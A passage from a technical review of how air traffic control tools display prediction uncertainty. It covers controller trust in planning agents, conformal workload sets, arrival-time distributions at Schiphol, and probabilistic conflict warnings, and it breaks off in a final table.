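*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users kept trusting a system after an update lowered its performance, and other research in which telling users about an update helped repair trust after failures. A notice may make controllers more cautious, but unless it describes the new errors, they still have to find them. Bansal and colleagues found that people learn where an AI fails more easily when its errors follow a simple pattern and are not random. This helps explain why controllers can learn where a conflict tool fails.

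Errors that vary from day to day are harder to assess, because an interval can account for some of them and a controller's experience for others, depending on whether the software or the controller has the relevant information. A controller who sees a storm on the radar can allow more time for arrivals without any help from the forecast. But if half the expected flights have not yet filed a plan, the forecast may look normal to the controller, while the software could count the missing plans and widen its interval. With the Geneva tools, controllers knew about the wind, but the software's calculation left it out.

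In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether an AI was right, using only the confidence it reported, and told them the answer after each judgment. When the AI was overconfident, participants learned to discount its reported confidence, and their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. In another group, high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern. A badly calibrated display can therefore still be useful if its errors are consistent and users see the outcomes quickly, though traffic managers often don't.

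### Showing the reasoning of Hawk and Falcon

Showing controllers how a tool reaches its decisions can also help them learn its weaknesses. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while they watched two software agents, Hawk and Falcon, run a simulated sector. Hawk follows rules and decides one clearance at a time, while Falcon optimises plans for several aircraft together. For a selected aircraft, the display marked the other traffic that limited the agent's options for it. The display also listed recent clearances and, for Falcon, drew the planned paths.

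The display let controllers find a specific fault. Hawk had marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it, but the second aircraft was only 12 knots faster and would need 25 minutes to gain 5 nautical miles. The controllers concluded that Hawk was too cautious about catch-ups. They would probably have needed many more examples to see this from Hawk's clearances alone.

The controllers could not understand why Hawk kept steering an aircraft that could have returned to its own route. Falcon's plans gave them more information, but one controller called it "a lot to interpret". Transparency could also reduce trust. When an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft, a controller described a growing "negativity" towards it, which may be the right response to a poor agent.

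These findings are preliminary, and Procter and colleagues do not say how many controllers took part. The sessions collected comments and did not measure whether controllers would accept good clearances and reject bad ones. The display also gave reasons and plans but did not show how likely a plan was to work, so it could help controllers notice a mistaken rule more easily than an uncertain forecast.

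### A default screen that shows only intent

In *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) propose showing controllers much less information about uncertainty. Their agent, Mallard, is meant for airspace in which aircraft follow fixed, GPS-guided lanes. Before it issues a clearance, Mallard is designed to simulate up to an hour of traffic with different winds, slow pilot responses and a 15-minute loss of radio contact. It accepts only plans that keep aircraft separated in all of these simulations. It also ties clearances to conditions instead of clock times. For example, an aircraft might turn once it is more than 5 nautical miles from another, so if it is running late, it turns later.

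The default screen would show the planned paths, the points at which clearances will be due, clearances ready for the controller to review, and conflict alerts with suggested solutions. Controllers would see the reasoning behind a decision only if they called it up. Kent and colleagues argue that showing it all the time would burden controllers unnecessarily during routine work.

This would keep the screen clear, but, as with the London workload forecast, the default result would not show the uncertainty used in the calculation. Suppose one plan keeps two aircraft at least 12 nautical miles apart in every simulation, while another brings them to within 5.1 in the worst case. Both pass the test, and the default screen as proposed would not distinguish them. The controller could ask for details, but would have no particular reason to ask about the second plan. Mallard's design also assumes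 no severe weather or system failure, so someone has to notice when either occurs.

Procter and Rouncefield (2026) argue that an agent's interface should help controllers adjust their trust in real time, rather than leave them to do it alone. A small mark beside plans with thin margins might do this without adding much clutter. Kent and colleagues have built prototypes of both the default screen and the detailed view, but have not yet tested with controllers how well either one works. In walkthroughs of the agent's decision logic, the controllers they consulted said it broadly matched their own reasoning.

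## A workload forecast that gives a set of levels with stated coverage

A workload tool from Arizona State University gives a set of possible levels, such as "3 to 5" on a scale of 1 to 7, with a stated probability that the set contains the right one. The London forecast gives supervisors only one number. Pang, Hu and colleagues produced these sets of levels with conformal prediction in *Air Traffic Controller Workload Level Prediction using Conformalized Dynamical Graph Learning* (2023).

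### How conformal prediction works

Suppose a model forecasts a sector's workload by giving a score to each of three levels: low, medium and high. The scores add up to 1 but may not match real frequencies. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* how to turn such scores into sets of levels with guaranteed coverage.

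The developer first sets aside some calibration cases that the model did not see in training. For each one, the developer measures how badly the model fits, for instance by subtracting from 1 the model's internal score for the level that occurred. If the workload was high, the misfit is 0.2 when the model gave "high" a score of 0.8, and 0.9 when it gave "high" a score of 0.1. The developer then sorts the misfits and picks a value near the top as the cut-off. In use, the tool shows every level whose misfit would be no greater than the cut-off.

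With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, the cut-off is the 90th smallest misfit. A new case brings the total to 100, and if it arises under the same conditions as the others, its misfit is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the lowest 90 places, and whenever it does, the set contains the actual level. For N calibration cases, the position of the cut-off is:

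k = (N + 1) × target coverage, rounded up

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses the same rule to decide when a monitor should alert, so that the monitor misses no more than a chosen share of cases.

If the 90th smallest misfit is 0.70, the tool shows every level with an internal score of at least 0.30.

| Internal scores for low, medium and high | What the supervisor sees |
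|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.85, 0.10 | Medium |
| 0.08, 0.50, 0.42 | Medium or high |
| 0.32, 0.35, 0.33 | Low, medium or high |

The method doesn't assume a bell curve. Its sets would reach 90% coverage even if the internal scores were random noise, but they would then be too large and arbitrary to help anyone.

The 90% coverage is also an average over all the calibration samples the developer might have drawn. A tool calibrated on one batch of 99 cases could easily have a true coverage of 86% or 94%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

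### Five levels out of seven

Pang and colleagues collected their data from six retired approach controllers, none of whom had worked at Phoenix, the simulated airport. Each handled arrivals in three 25-minute scenarios. The first was quiet, with up to 6 aircraft at a time, and the second was busy, with up to 21. The third was as busy as the second and added turbulence, a radio failure, a change of runway and an aircraft low on fuel. Three times in each scenario, a pop-up window prompted the controllers to rate their workload from 1 to 7.

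The model treats the traffic as a network in which each aircraft is a point and the links reflect the distances between aircraft. A height difference of 1,000 feet counts as much as 5 nautical miles. The model takes a snapshot every five seconds and estimates the workload level from the last three minutes of traffic. Because it estimates current workload, a supervisor could not yet use it to plan staffing 45 minutes ahead.

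The model's single best guess was right about 55% of the time in the quiet scenario, 74% in the busy one and 70% in the one with unusual events. A simple regression on the number of aircraft was right only about 31% of the time. Pang and colleagues then used conformal prediction with a target of 95%, and the resulting sets typically contained about five of the seven levels. Some of that width may come from their decision to fill gaps, so that a selection of levels 3, 5 and 7 would be shown as the range from 3 to 7.

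They checked the coverage in two ways. The first check compared the overall share of misses with the share they had accepted. These shares matched in both busy scenarios, but in the quiet one they differed at the low miss rates a user would want. The second check grouped the sets by size and calculated each group's coverage. Here coverage looked good in the quiet scenario but was too low in the busy ones. Both results for the busy scenarios can be right if sets of some sizes covered too much and others too little. The results for the quiet scenario are harder to reconcile, unless its sets covered more than they were supposed to.

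There are too few data to settle the question. Six controllers giving three ratings each produce at most 18 ratings per scenario, fewer than the 19 independent calibration cases the formula needs to give a usable cut-off for a 95% target. Pang and colleagues nominally had far more cases, because they interpolated between the ratings to get a level for every five seconds. But most of these levels are estimates rather than controllers' ratings, and successive cases share nearly all of their traffic data. Pang and colleagues also calibrated the sets on the same data they had used to tune the model, which can make the misfits look smaller than they would be on new traffic.

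Pang and colleagues also tested whether the calibration and test data came from the same distribution, as the guarantee requires. The p-values were all below one in 100 billion, which in this test is evidence that the distributions differ, but Pang and colleagues took them as confirmation that the distributions were the same. The overlap between cases exaggerates the evidence of a difference, but the result still doesn't support the assumption. Pang and colleagues blame poor data for much of the shortfall in coverage, and say they had to correct the original ratings before using them.

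### When a wide set is useful

A set that contains five of the seven workload levels rules out only two. A good test would be whether the tool's sets are smaller than a fixed list of common levels with the same coverage.

But the value of a set also depends on the decision. Suppose a supervisor splits a sector whenever the workload will reach level 6. A set of "1 to 5" is enough to decide against a split, even though it is wide, because every level in it is below 6. The narrower set "5 or 6" doesn't settle the decision. Neither does "3 to 7", and in that case the supervisor would do well to look at the traffic directly or ask the controller. A set like "3 to 7" is still more useful than a single "5" that is often wrong, as long as wide sets are rare enough for someone to follow them up.

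A set doesn't show how likely each level is, and this can matter more than its width. In the earlier staffing example, the supervisor needed to act whenever the chance of an overload was above 10%. With the cut-off of 0.70, internal scores of 0.03 for low, 0.72 for medium and 0.25 for high would produce a set containing only "medium". If those scores happen to match real frequencies, there is a 25% chance of high workload, and a supervisor who trusts the set wrongly decides not to act. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem that the link between a coverage guarantee and what a decision maker wants is unclear.

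Sets have helped people in simpler tasks. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, randomly assigned 450 people recruited online to label images, emotions in comments or names in sentences. Some had no help, some saw a model's top three answers, and some saw conformal sets with the same coverage as the top three. Conformal sets led to the highest accuracy in all three tasks, although they didn't consistently make people faster. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with the top three. But the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time, so people would have done better by always accepting it.

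The benefit was greatest when the set contained a single answer. The sets in the main experiment averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers out of 10 or 20. When Cresswell and colleagues used a less efficient procedure that raised the average set size in the emotion task from 2.49 to 2.77, accuracy fell to 56.9%. It is therefore doubtful that sets of five workload levels out of seven would help supervisors much. Pang and colleagues did not test how anyone would use their sets.

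A supervisor might find a wide set of levels more useful if it came with a reason. The 2025 model by Henderson and colleagues predicts how many instructions controllers will issue and can attribute that demand to specific aircraft. A display could show "medium or high" beside the three flights that account for most of the workload.

### Ninety per cent on average

As with the arrival intervals described earlier, average coverage can hide poor performance in storms. If a tool's sets contain the right level 95% of the time on six calm days and 60% of the time on one stormy day, its coverage over the week is still 90%. With 100 forecasts a day, the sets will miss the right level 30 times across the calm days and 40 times on the stormy day, so a forecast is eight times as likely to miss on the stormy day as on a calm one.

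The 90% is marginal coverage, meaning coverage averaged over all cases. Conditional coverage is stronger because it requires 90% coverage in every kind of situation. Conformal prediction guarantees only marginal coverage, and Angelopoulos and Bates note that no method can guarantee conditional coverage in general.

A developer can still look for the worst failures by dividing past forecasts into groups that matter to users, such as stormy and calm periods, calculating the coverage in each group, and reporting the lowest figure. Small groups give noisy results. With 50 independent stormy forecasts and a true coverage of 90%, the measured coverage would usually fall between about 82% and 98%, so 60% would be a clear failure, but 84% might be due to chance. Grouping by set size, as Pang and colleagues did, can also reveal problems in situations that nobody thought to list.

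If coverage falls short in stormy periods, the developer can calibrate them separately and give them their own cut-off, which will make their sets wider. A 90% target needs at least nine stormy cases for this to work at all, and many more for it to work reliably. The tool must also be able to assign each workload forecast to a group when it makes the forecast. It can use the weather forecast to do this for storms, but it has no such advance information about radio failures.

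Separate cut-offs don't correct for conditions that change over time. If an airport adopts new arrival routes, the misfits from last year's traffic may be smaller than this year's, which would make the cut-offs too low. Giving recent cases more weight can help, but the cut-offs then depend mostly on fewer cases, so coverage becomes less stable.

*Probabilistic Forecasting of Inbound Demand Using Conformal Prediction* (Simons, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft, tests another remedy on about two years of operational data from LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control organisation. It puts intervals around LVNL's existing point forecast of inbound traffic using adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the intervals after each outcome. With a 90% target, each outcome outside its interval raises the coverage setting nine times as much as each outcome inside lowers it, so the setting stays level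 when one outcome in ten falls outside.

These intervals stayed closer to 90% coverage over time than those with a fixed calibration, and were slightly narrower on average. Simons also compared the machine-learning approach with a simple statistical error margin, using a score that adds a penalty to the interval's width whenever the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better, and the machine-learning approach scored 25.1% lower. But an adaptive method widens its intervals only after some outcomes have fallen outside them, so the intervals can be too narrow when a storm arrives suddenly.

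Simons also tested retrospectively how well the forecasts would have predicted capacity breaches 150 minutes ahead. At some probability thresholds, the new forecasts gave fewer false alarms and missed fewer breaches than the point forecast. This result is more practical than good coverage, but a traffic manager would have to choose the threshold before seeing the outcomes.

A better test of conformal sets for controller workload itself would need more people than Pang and colleagues had. Lemetti, Meyer and colleagues collected data from 18 controllers in simulator runs with light, moderate and heavy task loads for *Predicting Air Traffic Controller Workload from Eye-Tracking Data with Machine Learning*. With only three levels, each would have more cases for calibration, but a set of two levels would rule out only one.

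### A probability for each constraint

When there are only two possible outcomes, a probability shows uncertainty better than a conformal set, which just contains both "yes" and "no" in an uncertain case. *Probabilistic Constraints Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification in Trajectory Based Operations (TBO)* (De Falco and Karaarslan, 2024) presents a EUROCONTROL model that gives a probability and a separate measure of uncertainty for each prediction.

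The model predicts whether controllers will apply a constraint from a letter of agreement between two control centres, such as the level at which a flight must cross from one centre to the next. Controllers do not always apply these constraints, and airlines have to load more fuel when they plan for them. Airlines therefore want to plan only for the constraints that controllers are likely to apply, but if they leave one out, the planned path can differ from the one that controllers expect.

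De Falco and Karaarslan used nearly ten million observations from 2023 and trained 50 models, each on a different random sample of the training data. They averaged the models' probabilities, and the average fell on the correct side of 50% in 82% of test cases. Controllers had applied the constraint in 45% of the observations, so always predicting "not applied" would be right about 55% of the time.

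The 50 separate estimates also give a clue to why a prediction is uncertain, as two invented cases show.

| Estimates from the 50 models | Average | Likely reason for the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| All give 50% | 50% | Controllers apply the constraint about half the time in such cases |
| Half give 10% and half give 90% | 50% | The models had too little similar traffic to learn from |

De Falco and Karaarslan measure the disagreement with entropy, a quantity that is zero when an outcome is certain and highest, at 0.693, when the probability is 50%:

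knowledge uncertainty = entropy of the average probability − average entropy of the 50 probabilities

When all the models give 50%, the disagreement is 0.693 − 0.693, or zero. When they split evenly between 10% and 90%, it is 0.693 − 0.325, or 0.368. The first term, total uncertainty, depends only on the average probability, so showing it beside that probability would add no information. Showing the disagreement could help users recognize a flight that is unlike those in the training data.

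Whether it would do so in practice is untested. Because De Falco and Karaarslan drew their test cases at random from the same year as the training data, few were unfamiliar, and knowledge uncertainty stayed close to zero even for badly wrong predictions. A low value therefore doesn't mean a prediction is right. They also found that the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the 50 estimates rose with knowledge uncertainty and could replace it. A user would probably find "50%, with estimates from 10% to 90%" easier to understand than an entropy of 0.368.

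The paper also suggests showing knowledge uncertainty as a colour. It leaves operational experts to decide how likely a constraint must be before an airline should plan for it, and whether anyone could use the uncertainty figure.

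## Arrival planning with the spread of arrival times on screen

An arrival manager is software that lists the flights approaching an airport and helps plan their landing order and times. Its user, the sequence manager, is usually an experienced controller who makes the plan, which colleagues then carry out by instructing pilots. Researchers at Delft University of Technology added the probability distribution of each flight's arrival time to the display. *Supporting Arrival Management Decisions by Visualising Uncertainty* (Tielrooij, Borst and colleagues, 2013) introduced the idea, and Tielrooij's doctoral dissertation, *Arrival Management Support in the Presence of Prediction Uncertainty* (2022), reports the main experiments.

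Planning early saves fuel. An aircraft can lose five minutes with a slight change of speed if asked two hours before landing, while a late request may mean a detour. But if the forecast was wrong, the sequence manager has to change the plan again, which can outweigh what the early decision saved. European airports therefore typically decide 30 to 40 minutes before landing. Planners lack confidence in predictions made further ahead, according to TU Delft's project page, *Supporting arrival management by visualizing uncertainty*.

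### Why arrival errors grow with look-ahead time

Small errors accumulate during a flight. If the headwind is 10 knots stronger than forecast, an aircraft flying at 450 knots falls about 40 seconds behind in half an hour and 80 seconds behind in an hour. Takeichi and Yamada (2019) point out in *Direct Modeling of Flight Time Uncertainty as a Function of Flight Condition* that changing weather makes this growth unavoidable even when speed, altitude and direction are constantly controlled.

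*Predicting Arrival Time Uncertainty from Actual Flight Information* (Tielrooij, Borst and colleagues, 2015) cites measurements of the error in arrival times predicted by aircraft's own flight computers. The standard deviation was 30 seconds at 20 minutes before arrival, 60 seconds at 30 minutes and 120 seconds at an hour. A busy runway takes a landing about every 80 seconds. If the errors are normally distributed and independent, two flights predicted to land 80 seconds apart have about a 3% chance of arriving in the opposite order when the predictions are made 20 minutes ahead, and about a 32% chance when they are made an hour ahead.

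As with the London forecast, flights that have not taken off are much harder to predict. A missing passenger can hold up a departure while the airline waits, or while staff find and unload the passenger's luggage. Such delays particularly affect forecasts for Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Its 20 busiest connections are all less than two hours' flight away, so many of the flights in a two-hour plan are still at the gate.

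Tielrooij and colleagues compared EUROCONTROL's predicted landing times with the final reported times for 195,759 flights to Schiphol in 2013. For flights with only a filed plan, the spread of errors hardly changed with look-ahead time. The arrival list as a whole is still less certain further ahead because more of its flights have yet to depart.

For flights already in the air, the spread did grow. The dissertation gives the width of the range containing the middle 95% of errors. It calls this range a confidence interval, but it is a prediction interval.

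| Time before predicted landing | Width for arrivals from 10:30 to 13:30 | Width for arrivals from 22:30 to 01:30 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 15 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 11 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 40 minutes | 7 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |

The 3-minute figures are somewhat uncertain. EUROCONTROL sent a new prediction only when the old one was off by more than five minutes or the flight's status changed, so Tielrooij had to estimate the smaller errors by interpolation. The 2015 paper gave wider intervals for midday arrivals: 17 minutes for predictions made an hour ahead and 12 minutes for those made half an hour ahead. The dissertation's figures are probably lower because it removes the error that remained 20 minutes before landing, much of which came from controllers directing the traffic.

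The errors for flights on the ground were also lopsided, as in Gilbo and Smith's American data, so Tielrooij and colleagues fitted Johnson distributions, a flexible family of curves, instead of a bell curve. They stored the results in a table by flight status, look-ahead time and time of day, so that software could quickly look up the distribution for any flight. By these figures, the London forecast's fixed standard deviation of 5 minutes would be too large for an airborne flight half an hour from landing.

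### From arrival times to runway demand

Most arrival managers show a timeline with a marker at each flight's predicted landing time. The Delft researchers converted the probability curves for these times into expected demand, so that the sequence manager would not have to work out what several overlapping curves meant for the runway.

Each landing reserves the runway for a required gap, which was 200 seconds in the first experiment. If the arrival time is certain, the flight appears as a block one unit high and 200 seconds long. Blocks that overlap stack up, and wherever the stack rises above a line at one unit, two aircraft need the runway at once. If the arrival time is uncertain, the block becomes a lower and wider hump. Its height is the probability that the aircraft has arrived within the last 200 seconds:

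expected demand at time t = P(arrived by t) − P(arrived by t − 200 seconds)

The London forecast uses the same kind of subtraction to place an aircraft on a leg of its route. The display adds up the humps of all the flights. A separate bar shows how long it would take to clear any excess demand by delaying aircraft, which is roughly the delay the last flight in a group would face.

The sequence manager could drag a flight to a new time, watch the demand change, and then confirm or cancel the move. The display was meant in particular to help the manager decide when to wait before moving a very uncertain flight and when to leave a larger gap around it.

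A weakness of expected demand appears when two flights are both predicted to land at 12:30. The figures below assume independent, normally distributed errors.

| Standard deviation of each arrival time | Highest expected demand (runway capacity is 1) | Chance that they arrive less than 200 seconds apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 2.0 | 100% |
| 50 seconds | 1.9 | Over 99% |
| 200 seconds | 0.8 | 52% |

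In the last row, demand stays below the capacity line even though the flights are more likely than not to need separating. An average does not show the chance of trouble, as with the expected count of five pairs in the London example. A planner who looked only for peaks above the line would miss this conflict until the predictions became more precise.

### Two experiments with novices

In the first experiment, Tielrooij asked 16 staff, students and former students of Delft's aerospace faculty to plan landings on one runway. None of them were air traffic controllers. Everyone worked with and without the uncertainty humps, and with and without the delay bar. The traffic ran at 30 times normal speed, so each flight crossed the two-hour timeline in four minutes.

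The traffic turned out to be so heavy that participants had little freedom to choose a strategy. For the second experiment, Tielrooij invited eight of them back, reduced the traffic, and taught them strategies. Software now corrected small spacing errors during the last simulated hour. The delay bar was always on, so only the uncertainty display varied.

| Effect of showing uncertainty | First experiment | Second experiment |
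|---|---|---|
| Timing of changes | No meaningful difference | Later, mainly in the busier scenario |
| Number of changes | Apparently lower in two of four scenarios | No significant difference |
| Aircraft too close at landing | More without the delay bar, no clear effect with it | No significant difference |
| Unnecessary changes to arrival times | Less without the delay bar, no clear effect with it | More in the quieter scenario, no clear effect in the busier one |
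| Workload | Slightly higher | Slightly higher |

Participants said they waited longer because conflicts were harder to see. Without the uncertainty shown, overlapping blocks formed obvious towers as soon as flights appeared, but showing it spread out the demand and flattened the towers. The longer wait didn't lead to fewer changes or better spacing, as it should have if it were a sensible response to uncertainty.

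The evidence for the delay is also weaker than it looks, because the statistical test treated about 300 changes in the busier scenario as independent when only eight people made them. A study of eight people could easily miss a modest benefit, so the null results are hard to interpret.

Participants in the second experiment moved relatively more of the flights with precise predictions when they could see the uncertainty, but the effect was small and statistically significant only in the busier scenario. They did not leave reliably larger gaps around uncertain flights. In interviews after the first experiment, two people described good uses of the information. One grouped the most certain flights together, and the other fixed those flights first because their times would hold. Others kept the edge of one flight's curve clear of the flight ahead but forgot that the flight ahead was uncertain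 too. When traffic was heavy, four people ignored the demand display and spaced the markers evenly.

The interviews covered how participants understood and used each part of the display, but did not establish which version they preferred. Most said the version with uncertainty needed more attention. Only three seemed to understand how the delay bar related to the excess demand.

These results are weak evidence that the extra information takes more of a planner's attention than it is worth, because the accelerated traffic took away the time that a real sequence manager would have two hours before landing. The simulated errors were also unusually easy to manage. Each prediction drifted steadily toward the true time, so participants could space two flights roughly and adjust the gap later. Real predictions can jump by many minutes when a departure is delayed, and a planner has more reason to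 want a warning about those jumps.

### Real errors and a simpler marker

Tielrooij later put error distributions from actual flights into the display, using an invented schedule with a landing every two and a half minutes. Two hours before landing, the curve for a flight with only a filed plan overlapped about 20 others. Tielrooij concluded that, with predictions of that quality, the display would offer little useful information more than 30 minutes ahead. The largest standard deviation in the experiments was 200 seconds, which gives a 95% interval about 13 minutes wide. That is realistic for many airborne flights, but the participants never had to plan around the greater uncertainty of a flight still at the gate.

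Real data also showed why uncertainty for each flight could still be useful. One flight, due in an hour but not known to have departed, had a 95% interval of 28 minutes, from 12:44 to 13:12. Another, 100 minutes from landing but already in the air, had an interval of only about 13 minutes. If no other flights were due near the second one, a planner could settle its landing time while leaving the first one open. A rule based only on look-ahead time would settle the first flight before the second, even though its arrival time was less certain.

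Better information about departures would narrow some of the intervals. Some airports share detailed progress reports with EUROCONTROL, and in an initial analysis, arrival predictions made around take-off were more precise for flights from those airports.

Tielrooij also proposed showing a "stable sequence horizon", the look-ahead time within which flights are unlikely to change places. It could appear as a single mark on the timeline, moving closer to landing when several uncertain flights are due together and further away on a quiet night. The sequence manager would know how much of the plan was safe to fix without reading 20 curves. The mark would not show which flight was causing the uncertainty, so the manager might still want to see the interval for an individual flight.

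### Controllers who absorbed larger errors

Experienced controllers can do well with poor predictions even when nobody tells them how poor the predictions are. In *The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Air Traffic Controller Performance*, Mercer, Bienert and colleagues describe a January 2013 simulation in which NASA researchers deliberately degraded the forecasts behind a set of arrival tools. Four retired controllers with 22 to 25 years' experience guided arrivals toward Atlanta. They worked in two pairs, each running its own copy of the same two sectors.

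The controllers had to keep aircraft separated and deliver each arrival to a waypoint within 20 seconds of its scheduled time. Their screens showed the predicted delay for each flight and warned of possible conflicts. They could also test a new route or speed before assigning it. None of these tools showed the uncertainty in the predictions.

The researchers introduced two kinds of error. The typical wind forecast error was 0, 10, 20 or 30 knots, and 40 knots in two later runs. Aircraft also climbed and descended differently than the software predicted. For example, an aircraft predicted to start its descent 100 nautical miles before the waypoint might start at 90 or 110, and the largest errors were about three times as big.

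In the 12 main runs, 578 of 598 aircraft (97%) crossed the waypoint within 25 seconds of schedule, and the share was at least 94% under every combination of errors. Average workload stayed between 2.2 and 2.4 on a scale of 1 to 6. It varied more with the traffic pattern, averaging 2.1 in one scenario and 2.5 in the other. With 40-knot wind errors, every aircraft was on time.

Each wind error stayed the same for a whole 55-minute run, so the controllers could learn from flights that kept arriving early or late and adjust their instructions. The software also helped them learn by recalculating the delay as soon as they entered a new speed. One pair tended to issue the routes they had worked out with the tools, while the other often used the route as a guide and gave headings instead. Both methods worked, though the second pair reported a higher workload. Mercer and colleagues believe that automation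 "does not have to be perfect, just predictable", and hope that further data will confirm it.

The safety results were less reassuring, because aircraft came too close together five times in the 23 runs. Each time, both the wind error (30 knots) and the aircraft error were large. Mercer and colleagues suggest that correcting for bad predictions may have distracted controllers from other traffic, but the evidence for this is thin. No aircraft came too close together in the two runs with even larger wind errors. Three of the five events happened in the most difficult traffic scenario, and in two of those three the controllers had only basic tools. The other two events involved the same controller and the same pair of aircraft.

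The simulation shows that skilled controllers can compensate for large, steady errors over roughly the last half hour before an approach, when they can correct an aircraft several times. A sequence manager working two hours ahead waits much longer to see the result of a decision. No run displayed the uncertainty, so the results cannot show whether displaying it would have helped. On-time delivery was already 97%, so any benefit would have had to appear elsewhere, such as in workload or separation. Mercer and colleagues expect that errors changing more often than every 55 minutes would disrupt the controllers' learning. Displaying uncertainty would be more useful in those conditions, if the software could detect the change before the controllers did.

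## Conflict warnings with bubbles, cones and graded risk

A controller with two aircraft on converging paths gets between one minute and half an hour of warning, depending on the tool, whereas a sequence manager working two hours ahead can leave an uncertain flight for later. *Tactical Controller Tool (TCT)*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, distinguishes three kinds of warning tool.

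| Tool | Look-ahead time | Data | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term conflict alert | 1 to 2 minutes | Radar tracks, usually assuming that each aircraft keeps to its present course | Last warning before two aircraft come too close |
| Tactical controller tool | Up to 5 to 8 minutes | Radar tracks, flight plans or both | Checking that current instructions keep aircraft apart |
| Medium-term conflict detection | Up to 20 to 30 minutes | Flight plans and the controller's instructions | Planning ahead |

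One version of the tactical tool extends both aircraft's present courses and shows how close they will come. According to SKYbrary, this lets controllers leave out the safety margins they add when they estimate the distance in their heads, so aircraft make smaller detours. SKYbrary also warns that tools using only radar are unreliable for climbing and descending aircraft, whose ground speed may change by more than 100 knots. If an aircraft's speed rises steadily by 100 knots over six minutes, it will be 5 nautical miles further along than the tool projected, a distance equal to the usual required separation. Controllers who have dropped the margin need to know when the displayed distance could be wrong by that much.

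### From yes or no to a probability

A yes-or-no tool compares the predicted closest distance with a limit. Calculating a probability requires an estimate of how large the prediction errors are. Kandoria, Kim and Samyal (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Against Operator-Conditioned Weather Hazards*, cite an estimate by Paielli and Erzberger that the uncertainty in an aircraft's position along its route grows by 0.25 nautical miles for every minute of look-ahead time, which is equivalent to a speed error of 15 knots.

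Suppose two aircraft at the same height and speed will cross at right angles, and their only position errors are along their routes, independent and normally distributed. The standard deviation of their closest distance then equals that of one aircraft's position. The chance of losing separation is the probability that the closest distance will be under 5 nautical miles.

| Time until they cross | Standard deviation | Chance of losing separation if predicted to pass 3 miles apart | Chance if predicted to pass 7 miles apart |
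|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.5 miles | Over 99% | Under 1% |
| 8 minutes | 2 miles | 84% | 16% |
| 20 minutes | 5 miles | 60% | 34% |

A yes-or-no tool with a limit of 5 miles would show a conflict for the first pair and nothing for the second at any look-ahead time. That would be right two minutes ahead, but twenty minutes ahead the two pairs are much more alike than the display makes them appear, and the controller has time to watch both. Most of the 7-mile pairs will need no action, so moving all of them early would waste fuel and effort.

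On these figures, a short-term alert has little uncertainty of this kind to show, and its user would have little time to interpret it. Its errors often have another cause. If the software assumes that a climbing aircraft will keep climbing, it may warn of a conflict with traffic above when the pilot is about to level off. Giving the software the level at which the pilot has been told to stop would fix this, but widening the predicted path would not. According to SKYbrary, some versions already include that level. The SESAR Joint Undertaking says alerts around airports also need their own tuning, because aircraft there turn more often and may fly closer together.

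### Bubbles, cones and what their edges mean

Radar screens show past, present and future aircraft positions without their uncertainty (Hurter et al., 2011), so controllers have to allow for it mentally. A designer can draw the uncertainty as a cone that widens ahead of the aircraft, or as a bubble around a single predicted position.

*The display of uncertainty information on the working position* (Schaefer, Gizdavu and Nicholls, 2004) describes a EUROCONTROL project that added "uncertainty bubbles" to two existing tools: a vertical assistance window, which shows climbing and descending aircraft in side view, and a medium-term conflict display. The bubbles showed the range of a prediction as well as its mean. Schaefer and colleagues ran experiments on how usable the tools were and how they might affect controllers' workload. They did not think uncertainty should always be eliminated, since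 doing so could leave the controller with too little flexibility.

A side view shows why the range might matter. Suppose one aircraft is flying level at 25,000 feet, and another is climbing and predicted to be at 23,500 feet when their paths cross. The required vertical separation is 1,000 feet, so the climbing aircraft can be no higher than 24,000 feet, which is 500 feet above its predicted height. If the standard deviation of the predicted height is 500 feet, a 90% bubble would reach from about 22,700 to 24,300 feet, past that limit, and the chance of losing separation is 16%. A controller could tell the climbing pilot to level off at 23,000 feet until the other aircraft has passed.

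Like any interval, a bubble needs a stated percentage, which is easier to get wrong on a map than on a timeline. If errors are normally distributed, one standard deviation either side of a predicted time covers 68% of outcomes. On a map, if the errors are equally large in every horizontal direction, a circle with a radius of one standard deviation covers only 39% of positions. Covering 90% requires a radius of about 2.1 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 2 miles, the software could draw a circle with a radius of 2 miles or 4.3 miles from the same forecast. A controller who took the smaller circle as the limit of where the aircraft could be would be wrong about 61% of the time.

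Kandoria and colleagues at SkyGrid, a Texas company, show how much can depend on this percentage. Their method checks flight plans before departure for small, highly automated aircraft on urban trips of 15 to 45 minutes. It isn't a controller's display, but it does draw regions around hazards and predicted paths. It compares when an aircraft may pass through an area with when bad weather will be there. In their demonstration over Houston, an aircraft was due to finish the first part of its route 600 seconds after departure, just as a hazard became active. The check found no conflict until they allowed for a further 139 seconds of uncertainty. The example shows how a point forecast can miss a conflict, but they designed the route to pass the simpler check, so it doesn't show how often that would happen.

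They also tested their uncertainty model on 23 airline flights. The actual flight time fell inside the model's band for 16 of them, or 70%, which they report as the method's accuracy. Their table of results shows that the band was one standard deviation either side, which should cover about 68% of flights, so 70% looks very close to the expected share. It would be a poor result for a 90% band. A band twice as wide would have contained 21 of the 23 flight times.

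The overall figure hides a serious problem, however. Five of the flights lasted less than 70 minutes, and the band missed all five.

| Actual flight time | Flights | Inside the band |
|---|---|---|
| Under 70 minutes | 5 | 0 |
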